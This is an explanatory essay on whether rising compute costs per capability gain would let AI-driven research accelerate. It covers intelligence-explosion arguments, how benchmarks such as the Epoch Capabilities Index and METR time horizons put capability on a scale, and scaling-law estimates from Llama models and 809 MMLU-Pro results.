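# How fast the cost of AI capability gains rises, and whether AI-driven research would speed up or slow down

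## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities from training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until they fit a very large amount of text and other data. Companies have made these models steadily more capable, but so far each further gain has taken several times as much computing as the last, along with more researchers, experiments and data. The models have also begun to do some of the research themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

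If each gain in AI capability costs more than the last, can AI that improves AI still make progress speed up? Rising costs slow progress, while AI systems that are better at research speed it up, so the answer depends on how strong each effect is. It also depends on what "speed up" means. A lab can move faster because it has bought more chips, or because a new tool has doubled every researcher's productivity once, with no further acceleration afterwards. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for a stronger case, in which AI systems are enough to make progress go faster without growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input.

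### Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that such an acceleration must come. He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design machines better than itself, and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

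Good's premises don't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because they leave open how much better each machine is than the last and how much work each improvement takes. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is ten points better on some scale, the successor designs one that is five points better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds twenty points. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find.

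*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the missing quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses its thinking to make faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more thinking, and it reinvests the gain. The result depends on how much thinking it gains for each unit it puts in. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to *k* new neutrons, so the reaction would grow if *k* was above one and die away if it was below. Fermi's pile ran at a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every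 tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long a return takes to arrive as well as on its size. These delays vary widely for AI, since new software can be running in days while a new chip factory takes years.

Yudkowsky sets out the case for an "intelligence fizzle" (*k* well below one) before arguing against it. This case bears most directly on rising cost, because it holds that for most interesting tasks, equal gains in performance take exponentially growing amounts of computing. An AI that invests an amount of work *w* in itself would therefore get back only the logarithm of *w*. (The base-ten logarithm of a number is how many tens you multiply together to reach it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3.) Investing 1,000 units of work would return 3 units of improvement. Adding those 3 to the original 1,000 would raise the return only to 3.0013, and the next round would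 add less than a millionth of a unit.

The arithmetic is right, but adding the 3 to the 1,000 assumes that one unit of improvement is worth one unit of work. The exponential cost of performance does not require this. If each unit of improvement instead made the AI's work ten times as productive, 3 units would turn 1,000 units of work into a million, and the next return would be 6.

Yudkowsky's own evidence against the fizzle is suggestive at best. He argues that human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He concedes that the comparison is grossly oversimplified, and natural selection is a poor stand-in for a research laboratory. Chess is a closer comparison. Each doubling of computing power lets an unchanged chess program search a fixed amount deeper and seems to raise its rating by a roughly fixed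 amount, which is exactly the fizzle's pattern. But chess algorithms were improving much faster than chess hardware, so the computing power an unchanged program needed to improve was a bad guide to what further progress in chess required.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same issue into a formula in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives it as:

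*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise, especially after a "crossover" at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and thought recalcitrance was more likely to fall than to rise. On this view, AI would probably take between minutes and years to go from human level to far beyond it, though Bostrom did not rule out decades.

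Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, showed how much the growth of intelligence depends on recalcitrance, the denominator. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Benthall adds that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. That is too strong, because Bostrom's chapter allows for it in several routes to greater intelligence other than AI, such as drugs and better organisations. For AI, though, Bostrom did lean against rising recalcitrance.

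Benthall's more damaging objection is that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way and gives no units for any of the three terms. A quantity that goes 10, 100, 1,000 grows exponentially, while its logarithm goes 1, 2, 3 and grows linearly, so without an agreed scale the same machine's progress could be called either. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum essay, finds three meanings of intelligence in the book (the whole range of human mental skills, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning), which leaves no single variable to put into the equation. A reader replied that an AI could improve on several variables at once. That seems fair, but the formula would then need a line for each variable and some account of how they interact. Researchers now have measured scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research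 group Epoch AI estimates from many tests, but its unit may not be the one that matters for doing research.

### Equal steps at multiplying cost

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Because the numbers are so large, people count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude, with each whole-number generation of its GPT models until GPT-5 broke the pattern, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

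Logarithms turn multiplication into equal steps, which is why they suit this subject. Take an invented model whose capability score rises by ten points whenever its training compute rises tenfold:

| Capability score | Training compute (units) | Logarithm of compute | Extra compute per added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 100 | 2 | 9 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 3 | 90 |

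The last column shows the marginal cost of capability, which is the extra effort needed to raise the score by one unit, averaged here over each step. It increases tenfold at every step, while the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Rising marginal cost does not slow progress as long as the budget multiplies too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so the invented model would gain its ten points every 17 months for as long as someone kept paying. For the score to rise faster, compute would have to grow more than fivefold a year, or better methods would have to contribute more. If compute stopped growing, all further gains would have to come from better methods.

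### What goes into a model

Training compute usually means the compute used in the final run, which produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest of OpenAI's total of about $5 billion went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing ideas and training models that were never released. The final run's share of computing operations is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do. Still, a graph of capability against training compute leaves out most of the computing that made the capability possible.

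It also leaves out the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and other estimates that staff numbers at the leading labs have doubled or tripled each year. Data is another input, and its quality matters as much as its amount.

Inference is the computing a model does after training, while it answers. More inference can produce a better answer from the same model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference for its users. Inference has recently become a research input too, because AI agents that write a lab's code run on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues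 quote this figure but could find no data on what any lab spends on internal coding inference.

All these inputs have grown together, so their separate effects are hard to tell apart. While training compute grew about fivefold a year, training datasets grew about 2.5-fold, and the labs' chip stocks and headcounts multiplied as well. Suppose a lab triples both its compute and its staff every year, and its models gain ten points every year. That record is equally consistent with the gains coming entirely from compute, entirely from the researchers, or from any mix of the two. More years of the same pattern would not separate the two effects, because that would require a year in which one input changed without the other.

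Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model output as *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), where *K* is computing resources, *L* is the number of people in relevant jobs, *A* is a catch-all for productivity, and α is the percentage by which output rises when computing rises by 1%. They did not estimate α from the trend because a few decades of annual figures, each close to the one before, make a small sample. Instead, they used the share of value added that research organisations in the United States pay as wages, which is about 80% and leaves 0.20 for α. The split between machines and people therefore rests on an assumption about how firms pay for inputs, and nobody has observed it directly. With α at 0.20, the model fits the long record of papers and patents fairly well. Scores on machine-learning tests have risen considerably faster than papers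 and patents, perhaps because the computing devoted to AI has grown faster than the whole-industry figures used in the model.

The categories overlap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what people credit to better algorithms may come from better data, or from a handful of methods that help more the larger the training run. Ho and Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, conclude that the debate relies on weaker data than most people realise and that experiments would do most to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which a lab would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare what they produce. This would be expensive, so as a cheaper substitute they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

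### Three questions that often pass for one

"Capability is getting more expensive" can mean that a gain takes more compute. The invented table shows only how many times more training compute is needed to gain another ten points when methods are held fixed.

Rising cost can also mean that a gain takes more research: more work by researchers and more experiments to find methods good enough for another ten points with the same training compute. The compute and the research needed for a gain don't have to rise together. A lab might need much more compute to improve capability through compute alone, while improvements in method that take little research remain available, as happened in chess.

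We cannot tell from the cost of a capability gain how much it will help further research. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use, when its own engineers spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. An AI that could do most of an engineer's job would help much more, but a higher score does not guarantee that an AI can do that. Salvaggio objects that recent models have gained most on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as code, and that this does not show they have gained the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

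The fizzle argument treats the large amount of compute needed for capability gains as enough to answer all three questions. Good assumed that AI would help with research and did not ask how much compute the gains would take. If two labs both need the compute shown in the invented table, they can still have very different prospects. A model with ten more points might let staff at one lab find improvements 5% faster, while at the other it doubles their pace. Cunningham and colleagues regard the response of capability to compute as the best measured of these quantities, and the help to research as the hardest to measure.

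## How general capability is put on a scale

To measure how capability responds to compute, researchers need a number for capability. They usually start from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that many models attempt. A single benchmark can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. GPT-4 scored 92% in 2023 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which left later models almost no room to do better. On the OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set modelled on an American competition exam, Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1% and GPT-5 at 87%. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which is harder still, GPT-5 scored about 25%. Models tend to get close to the maximum score on a benchmark within one to three years, so no single benchmark can track progress for long.

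### Joining the benchmarks together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale. They give each AI model a single number, its capability, and each benchmark two numbers, its difficulty and its slope. The predicted score is:

*score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))*

Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. Equal gains in capability therefore raise the score by less and less near the top. The log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure) instead rise linearly with capability, at a rate set by the slope.

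Suppose models A and B take an easy test with a slope of 1. A scores 27% and B scores 73%, so their log-odds are −1 and +1, and B is two units above A. B and a third model, C, then take a harder test, also with a slope of 1, and B scores 27% and C scores 73%. C is therefore two units above B and four above A, although A and C never took the same test.

Nobody knows the slopes in advance, and they affect the measured distance between models. If the harder test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put C only one unit above B. Estimating the slopes requires scores from models run on several of the same tests. If the gap in log-odds between two models is twice as large on one test as on another, the first test has twice the slope.

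Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible pairings, even after they dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They did not use release dates or training compute in the fit, so if capability rises steadily with time, or with the logarithm of compute, the method did not build that pattern in.

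The scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. If you add 5 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predicted scores. The predictions also stay the same if you double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Calling GPT-5 66% more capable would be meaningless, because a different zero would give a different percentage. Comparisons between gaps don't depend on the choice of zero or unit, so the small reasoning model o1-mini, at 2.16, would still be about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 if either were changed.

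### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation with more convenient numbers. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points.

How much an ECI point raises a model's score on a particular benchmark depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4): WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. A model that goes from 140 to 150 should improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. This ten-point gain roughly doubles the odds of success on WeirdML and multiplies them by about eight on ARC-AGI.

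Epoch AI changed how it estimates these numbers in November 2026, and its *Our latest work* page dates the report on the change, by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, to 4 November. The old method looked for the single set of values that fitted best. The new Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible values for every capability and difficulty, and gives more weight to combinations that make the observed scores likely. Epoch publishes each model's average with a 90% credible interval, which holds the middle 90% of plausible values. Each benchmark also gets its own noise level, because some tests give more erratic results than others. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% give little information.

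Each combination contains a value for every model, so Epoch can count how often one model ranks above another. The two reference models have no interval because Epoch fixes their values by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

The following values, from Epoch AI, predate the new method.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
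| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The frontier has moved slightly since. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 at 166, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index.

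Fable 5.1 has a different score in each of these accounts. Epoch estimates all the models together, so a new result for one can shift the score of another that nobody has retested. A two-point difference is also well inside the intervals in the table. The index can show that the leading models of 2026 are far ahead of GPT-5, but it can't reliably rank models that are a point or two apart.

Precision is worse at the bottom of the scale, where data are sparse. LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, scores 96, with an interval from about 86 to 103. Precision also falls at the top, where the tests run out of hard questions. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. In that version, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.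 According to the post, the exact curves shouldn't be trusted, but the widening follows from the shape of the sigmoid, because a large change in capability near the ceiling changes the score only slightly.

Most models score close to zero on new benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think this led them to overestimate how difficult the newest ones are.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success changes as tasks get longer. The horizon is the point where that curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes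 a person two hours.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that METR's curve is basically the one behind the ECI:

*chance of success = σ(slope × (log horizon − log task length))*

METR uses the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. But it measures difficulty directly, by timing people, whereas Epoch has to infer it from the models' scores.

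If both methods measure much the same thing, capability scores should predict the logarithm of time horizons, and they do. Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had tested, fitted a straight line to a random 60% or so of them and used the rest as a check. The result was:

*horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)*

The fit has an R² of 0.85, so capability accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks with enough data to compare had a median R² of 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a close fit can easily occur by chance.

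By this formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI gives nearly the same figure, reporting that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the horizon when the index launched.

The table below uses four real models to show how the formula affects the way progress looks. Ho and colleagues' estimates of their capabilities happen to be almost evenly spaced. The third column gives the horizon that the formula predicts, which differs somewhat from METR's own measurements. The last column gives the predicted score on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 2.

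| Model | Capability | Predicted horizon | Score on invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes | 68% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 89% |

Every column covers the same models. Their capability rises by 0.37, 0.31 and 0.37, which is close to a straight line. Their horizon rises by 11 minutes, then 31, then 135, so progress seems to be speeding up sharply. Their benchmark score rises by 18 percentage points, then 12, then 9, so progress seems to be slowing down.

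### Diminishing returns depend on the scale

Relabeling the scores also changes how much compute each added point takes, even though the model and its training compute stay the same. The invented model needed 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of training compute to score 10, 20, 30 and 40. If we relabel those scores 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, they stay in the same order, but every added point now takes one unit of compute, and the diminishing returns disappear. If we relabel them 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, the compute needed per added point falls tenfold at each step.

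Benchmark scores contain more information than a ranking, but they can't rule out the odder scales by themselves. Any rescaling that keeps the models in order will predict exactly the same scores, as long as you rewrite the curve to match. For example, METR's equation gives each task the same chance of success whether you write it with the horizon or with the logarithm of the horizon.

The method arrives at a single scale by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, only shifted and stretched. Lewis doubts that this holds for AI benchmarks, and notes that without the assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. The evidence also gives little reason to prefer this particular curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted about equally well (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864). Lewis concedes that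 this change would leave the broad picture much the same. But the two curves are close over the middle range of scores, so their agreement doesn't show that the spacing between models is right.

Epoch calls the ECI linear and says that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, though it accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Many people thought the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was bigger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but Ho and colleagues' method made the second jump possibly twice as large as the first. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early models' scores unreliable. Lewis says the spacing comes from the modelling assumptions, so there was never much reason to expect it to match people's impressions. The sparse data are a real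 problem, but better data alone would not make equal steps on the scale equally impressive.

Lewis uses two versions of Claude to question whether capability is proportional to time horizon, even though time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit. METR estimated the horizon at 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a greater advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

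Lewis suspects that much of the exponential growth reflects how people work. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need multiplies, and a less able person takes some constant multiple of a more able person's time. A doctoral student in mathematics might take an hour to answer an exam question that would take a layperson weeks of study, but few people would treat the ratio of those times as the ratio of their mathematical abilities. If this holds in general, steady improvement in a model would appear as exponential growth in its horizon. However, employers pay for labour by the hour, so even if nobody would call a model twice as clever for doing tasks twice as long, it may be worth about twice as much to them.

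A logarithmic scale of effective compute is a reasonable choice for measuring general capability because different benchmarks behave in much the same way on it, which makes it simpler to use. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. When models' benchmark scores are plotted against it on a logarithmic axis, the curves for different benchmarks are fairly symmetric and similar in width, and most rise from near failure to near success over roughly half an order of magnitude to two. On a linear axis, the curves would be lopsided, and a curve centred on a hundred times more compute would be about a hundred times wider.

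Modern IQ tests use the same kind of equation, in which a person's chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises. If the logarithm of effective compute is to AI what IQ is to people, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points on a familiar scale. But IQ has the same difficulty. Traditional tests rank people and then convert the ranks to fit a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by convention, as Lewis notes. Human tests also have far better data behind them, with hundreds of questions and thousands of people, compared with about 50 benchmarks and 200 models for the ECI.

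The curves may be uniform because of how designers build benchmarks. A new test that models already pass is of little use, so designers choose questions that current models mostly fail, and mix easier and harder ones so that the test lasts. Epoch also looks for benchmarks that models have not yet maxed out. If designers aim for a test that lasts a year or two, and effective compute grows by about the same factor every year, the curves will have similar widths on a logarithmic axis, whatever the relation between compute and intelligence.

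The tests have changed along with the models. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Newer tests could simply separate models more sharply, which the equation can handle. But a change in the tests could also be showing up in the equation as a change in the models.

This removes the main reason for thinking the logarithmic scale is the natural one, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. The scale is still convenient because straight lines are easy to compare and extrapolate.

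Some quantities don't depend on the scale. If a new method matches GPT-4 with a tenth of the training compute, it does so on every scale that ranks the models in the same order. How much more compute it took to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's is also the same on all of these scales. But whether one jump took more compute *per unit of capability* than another depends on the scale, so anyone who says that returns are diminishing needs to say how they are measuring capability.

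### One number for many abilities

A single score works as well as it does because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues' equation reproduced the real scores with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash doing worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

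Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, Epoch's head of benchmarks, in which two independent components explained most of the variation in the scores. The first was close to general capability. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", was a pattern of strong coding but weak vision and maths, common in Claude models.

Epoch now publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 170 in maths has the maths results expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher in software engineering (167). Much of AI research consists of writing and running software, so the general ranking could be the wrong guide to which model would help more. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get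 a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

The general score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards maths and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would make the same questions count about twice as much. Developers can also train their models for particular tests, which raises the score without a matching gain on other tasks.

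Epoch has compared the index with real work at its own offices. Mantell and Stewart describe how, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65% by the standards Epoch applies to human work. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI.

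Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models' benchmark results differ from their performance at real work. Designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI models rather than people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. The work at Epoch also required models to gather their own context and cope with messier problems. A handful of tasks at one research organisation is a narrow sample, and a model can be very useful without meeting the standard for an employee. But a model that does two-thirds of a task well leaves a person to find and finish the rest, and the time it saves depends on how long that takes.

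## How much compute each gain in capability takes

Researchers could put a price on better predictions years before they had a scale for general capability. In the main phase of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and researchers call its average error the loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a small power of training compute:

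*loss = constant × compute^(−α)*

Halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. That is about a thousand times as much if α is 0.1 and about a million times if α is 0.05. Each further halving multiplies compute by the same factor.

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind split the loss into a floor that no amount of training removes, a part that shrinks as the model gets more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and a part that shrinks with more data. Extra compute can therefore only reduce the loss above the floor, and a lab that keeps enlarging its model without adding data gets smaller and smaller improvements. The basic pattern still held in 2026, when *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* fit standard language models again and found the same approximate power law.

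A model's loss is an imperfect guide to its abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites several studies in which benchmark scores were noisy and only weakly related to the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a predictable relation between training compute and benchmark accuracy, without using the loss as an intermediate step. Most estimates of how much compute a capability gain takes now use this direct approach.

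### The price of one more point

Ho and colleagues relate their capability score to training compute like this:

*capability = k × ln(compute) + b*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how strongly capability responds to compute, and b rises as methods improve. With methods fixed, a small amount of extra compute ΔC raises the logarithm by ΔC/C, so it raises capability by k × ΔC/C. The marginal compute needed per unit of capability is therefore C/k. A lab that has scaled up its compute a hundredfold needs a hundred times as much extra compute for the same small improvement.

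Ho and colleagues' central estimate of k is 0.168. At that value, a gain of 0.01 units, about a quarter of an ECI point, takes roughly 6% more compute. That is an extra 6 × 10²² FLOP for a lab that starts from 10²⁴ FLOP, and 6 × 10²⁴ for one that starts from 10²⁶. Each further 0.01 units takes more compute than the last, and a larger gain multiplies total compute by e^(gain/k). Gaining ten ECI points (0.42 units) takes about 12 times the compute, and gaining ten more takes 12 times that. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 ECI points.

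Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of open models from Meta, with four models in each. The slope was 0.18 for the original LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. They compared models only within a family because those models share the same algorithms and data. Across the industry, labs improved their methods while also buying more compute, so fitting one line through all models would count some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. When Ho and colleagues fitted that line, k was higher, as expected, at 0.22.

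Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year in the data. With k at 0.168, this takes e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26, times as much effective compute each year as the year before. Physical training compute grew about fivefold a year, so better methods must supply the remaining factor of about five.

The figure of 26 is less certain than it looks, because k is in an exponent. With Llama 2's value of k, the same growth would need 16 times more effective compute a year, and with Llama 3.1's value, 98 times. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

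### Whether the curve flattens

Epoch AI has since published new scores for the same models, which allow a rough check. The number in a Llama model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of training data, and Meta used about the same amount of data for every size within each of these two families, so compute within a family is roughly proportional to size.

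| Step | Increase in compute | Gain in ECI points | Gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 10 times | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 8.8 times | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 5.8 times | 3.5 | 4.6 |

Gaining ten more points would take about 4.5 times the compute if the rate in the top row held, and about 150 times if the rate in the bottom row did. Each doubling of compute therefore seems to add fewer points as models get better. If scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the rate would be the same in every row.

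These scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90% intervals for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B overlap, running from 120.1 to 127.3 for the 70B model and from 124.7 to 130.8 for the 405B model. With k at 0.168, a 5.8-fold increase in compute should add about 7 points. If the 70B model's true score were 122, well inside its interval, the 405B model's score of 129 would match that prediction. The smaller models' scores are at least as uncertain. Llama 2 34B scores a point below Llama 2 13B despite using about 2.6 times the compute, and the extra compute is unlikely to have made it worse.

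Meta also made the biggest Llama 3.1 model larger than the others without giving it more training data. According to Hoffmann, this doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited data, so some flattening should appear even if using compute to increase both size and data still improves models as much as before. Comparing a step near 100 with one near 125 also depends on how the ECI spaces its points, which is partly a convention. I would not put much weight on the bottom row of the table alone, but there are other signs of flattening.

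### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, had far more models to work with. They collected 809, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They adjusted the scores so that pure guessing earns zero, converted them to log-odds and fitted this equation:

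*log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder*

The period effect captures methods that spread across the whole field. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, captures anything that lets one company get better results than others from the same compute. The remainder is whatever is specific to a single model.

A slope of 0.79 means that ten times more compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 80% has 1.39 and a score of 95% has 2.94. Going from 50% to 80% therefore takes 1.39/0.79 = 1.75 orders of magnitude, or about 57 times the compute. Going from 80% to 95% takes 1.56/0.79 = 1.97 orders of magnitude, or about 94 times. The second gain is half as large in percentage points, but it takes a larger multiple of an amount of compute that is already 57 times the original. Going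 all the way from 50% to 95% takes about 5,300 times the original compute.

Mertens and colleagues also fitted the ten major developers separately, split at the median training compute. The slopes differ a lot, and so do the costs they imply:

| Models | Slope | Compute from 50% to 80% | Compute from 80% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 57 times | 94 times |
| Major developers, less compute | 1.10 | 18 times | 26 times |
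| Major developers, more compute | 0.47 | about 900 times | about 2,100 times |

The gap between 1.10 and 0.47 is the other sign that returns flatten at the top, and it is more than twice its standard error. But each half contains only 61 models, and the larger ones include proprietary systems whose compute outsiders had to guess. Random errors in the compute figures make a fitted line flatter than the true one, so poor data would produce the same pattern as diminishing returns. Mertens and colleagues also checked whether the slope had changed over time and found it slightly higher in the later periods, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some flattening seems likely to me when methods are held fixed, but nobody has measured how much.

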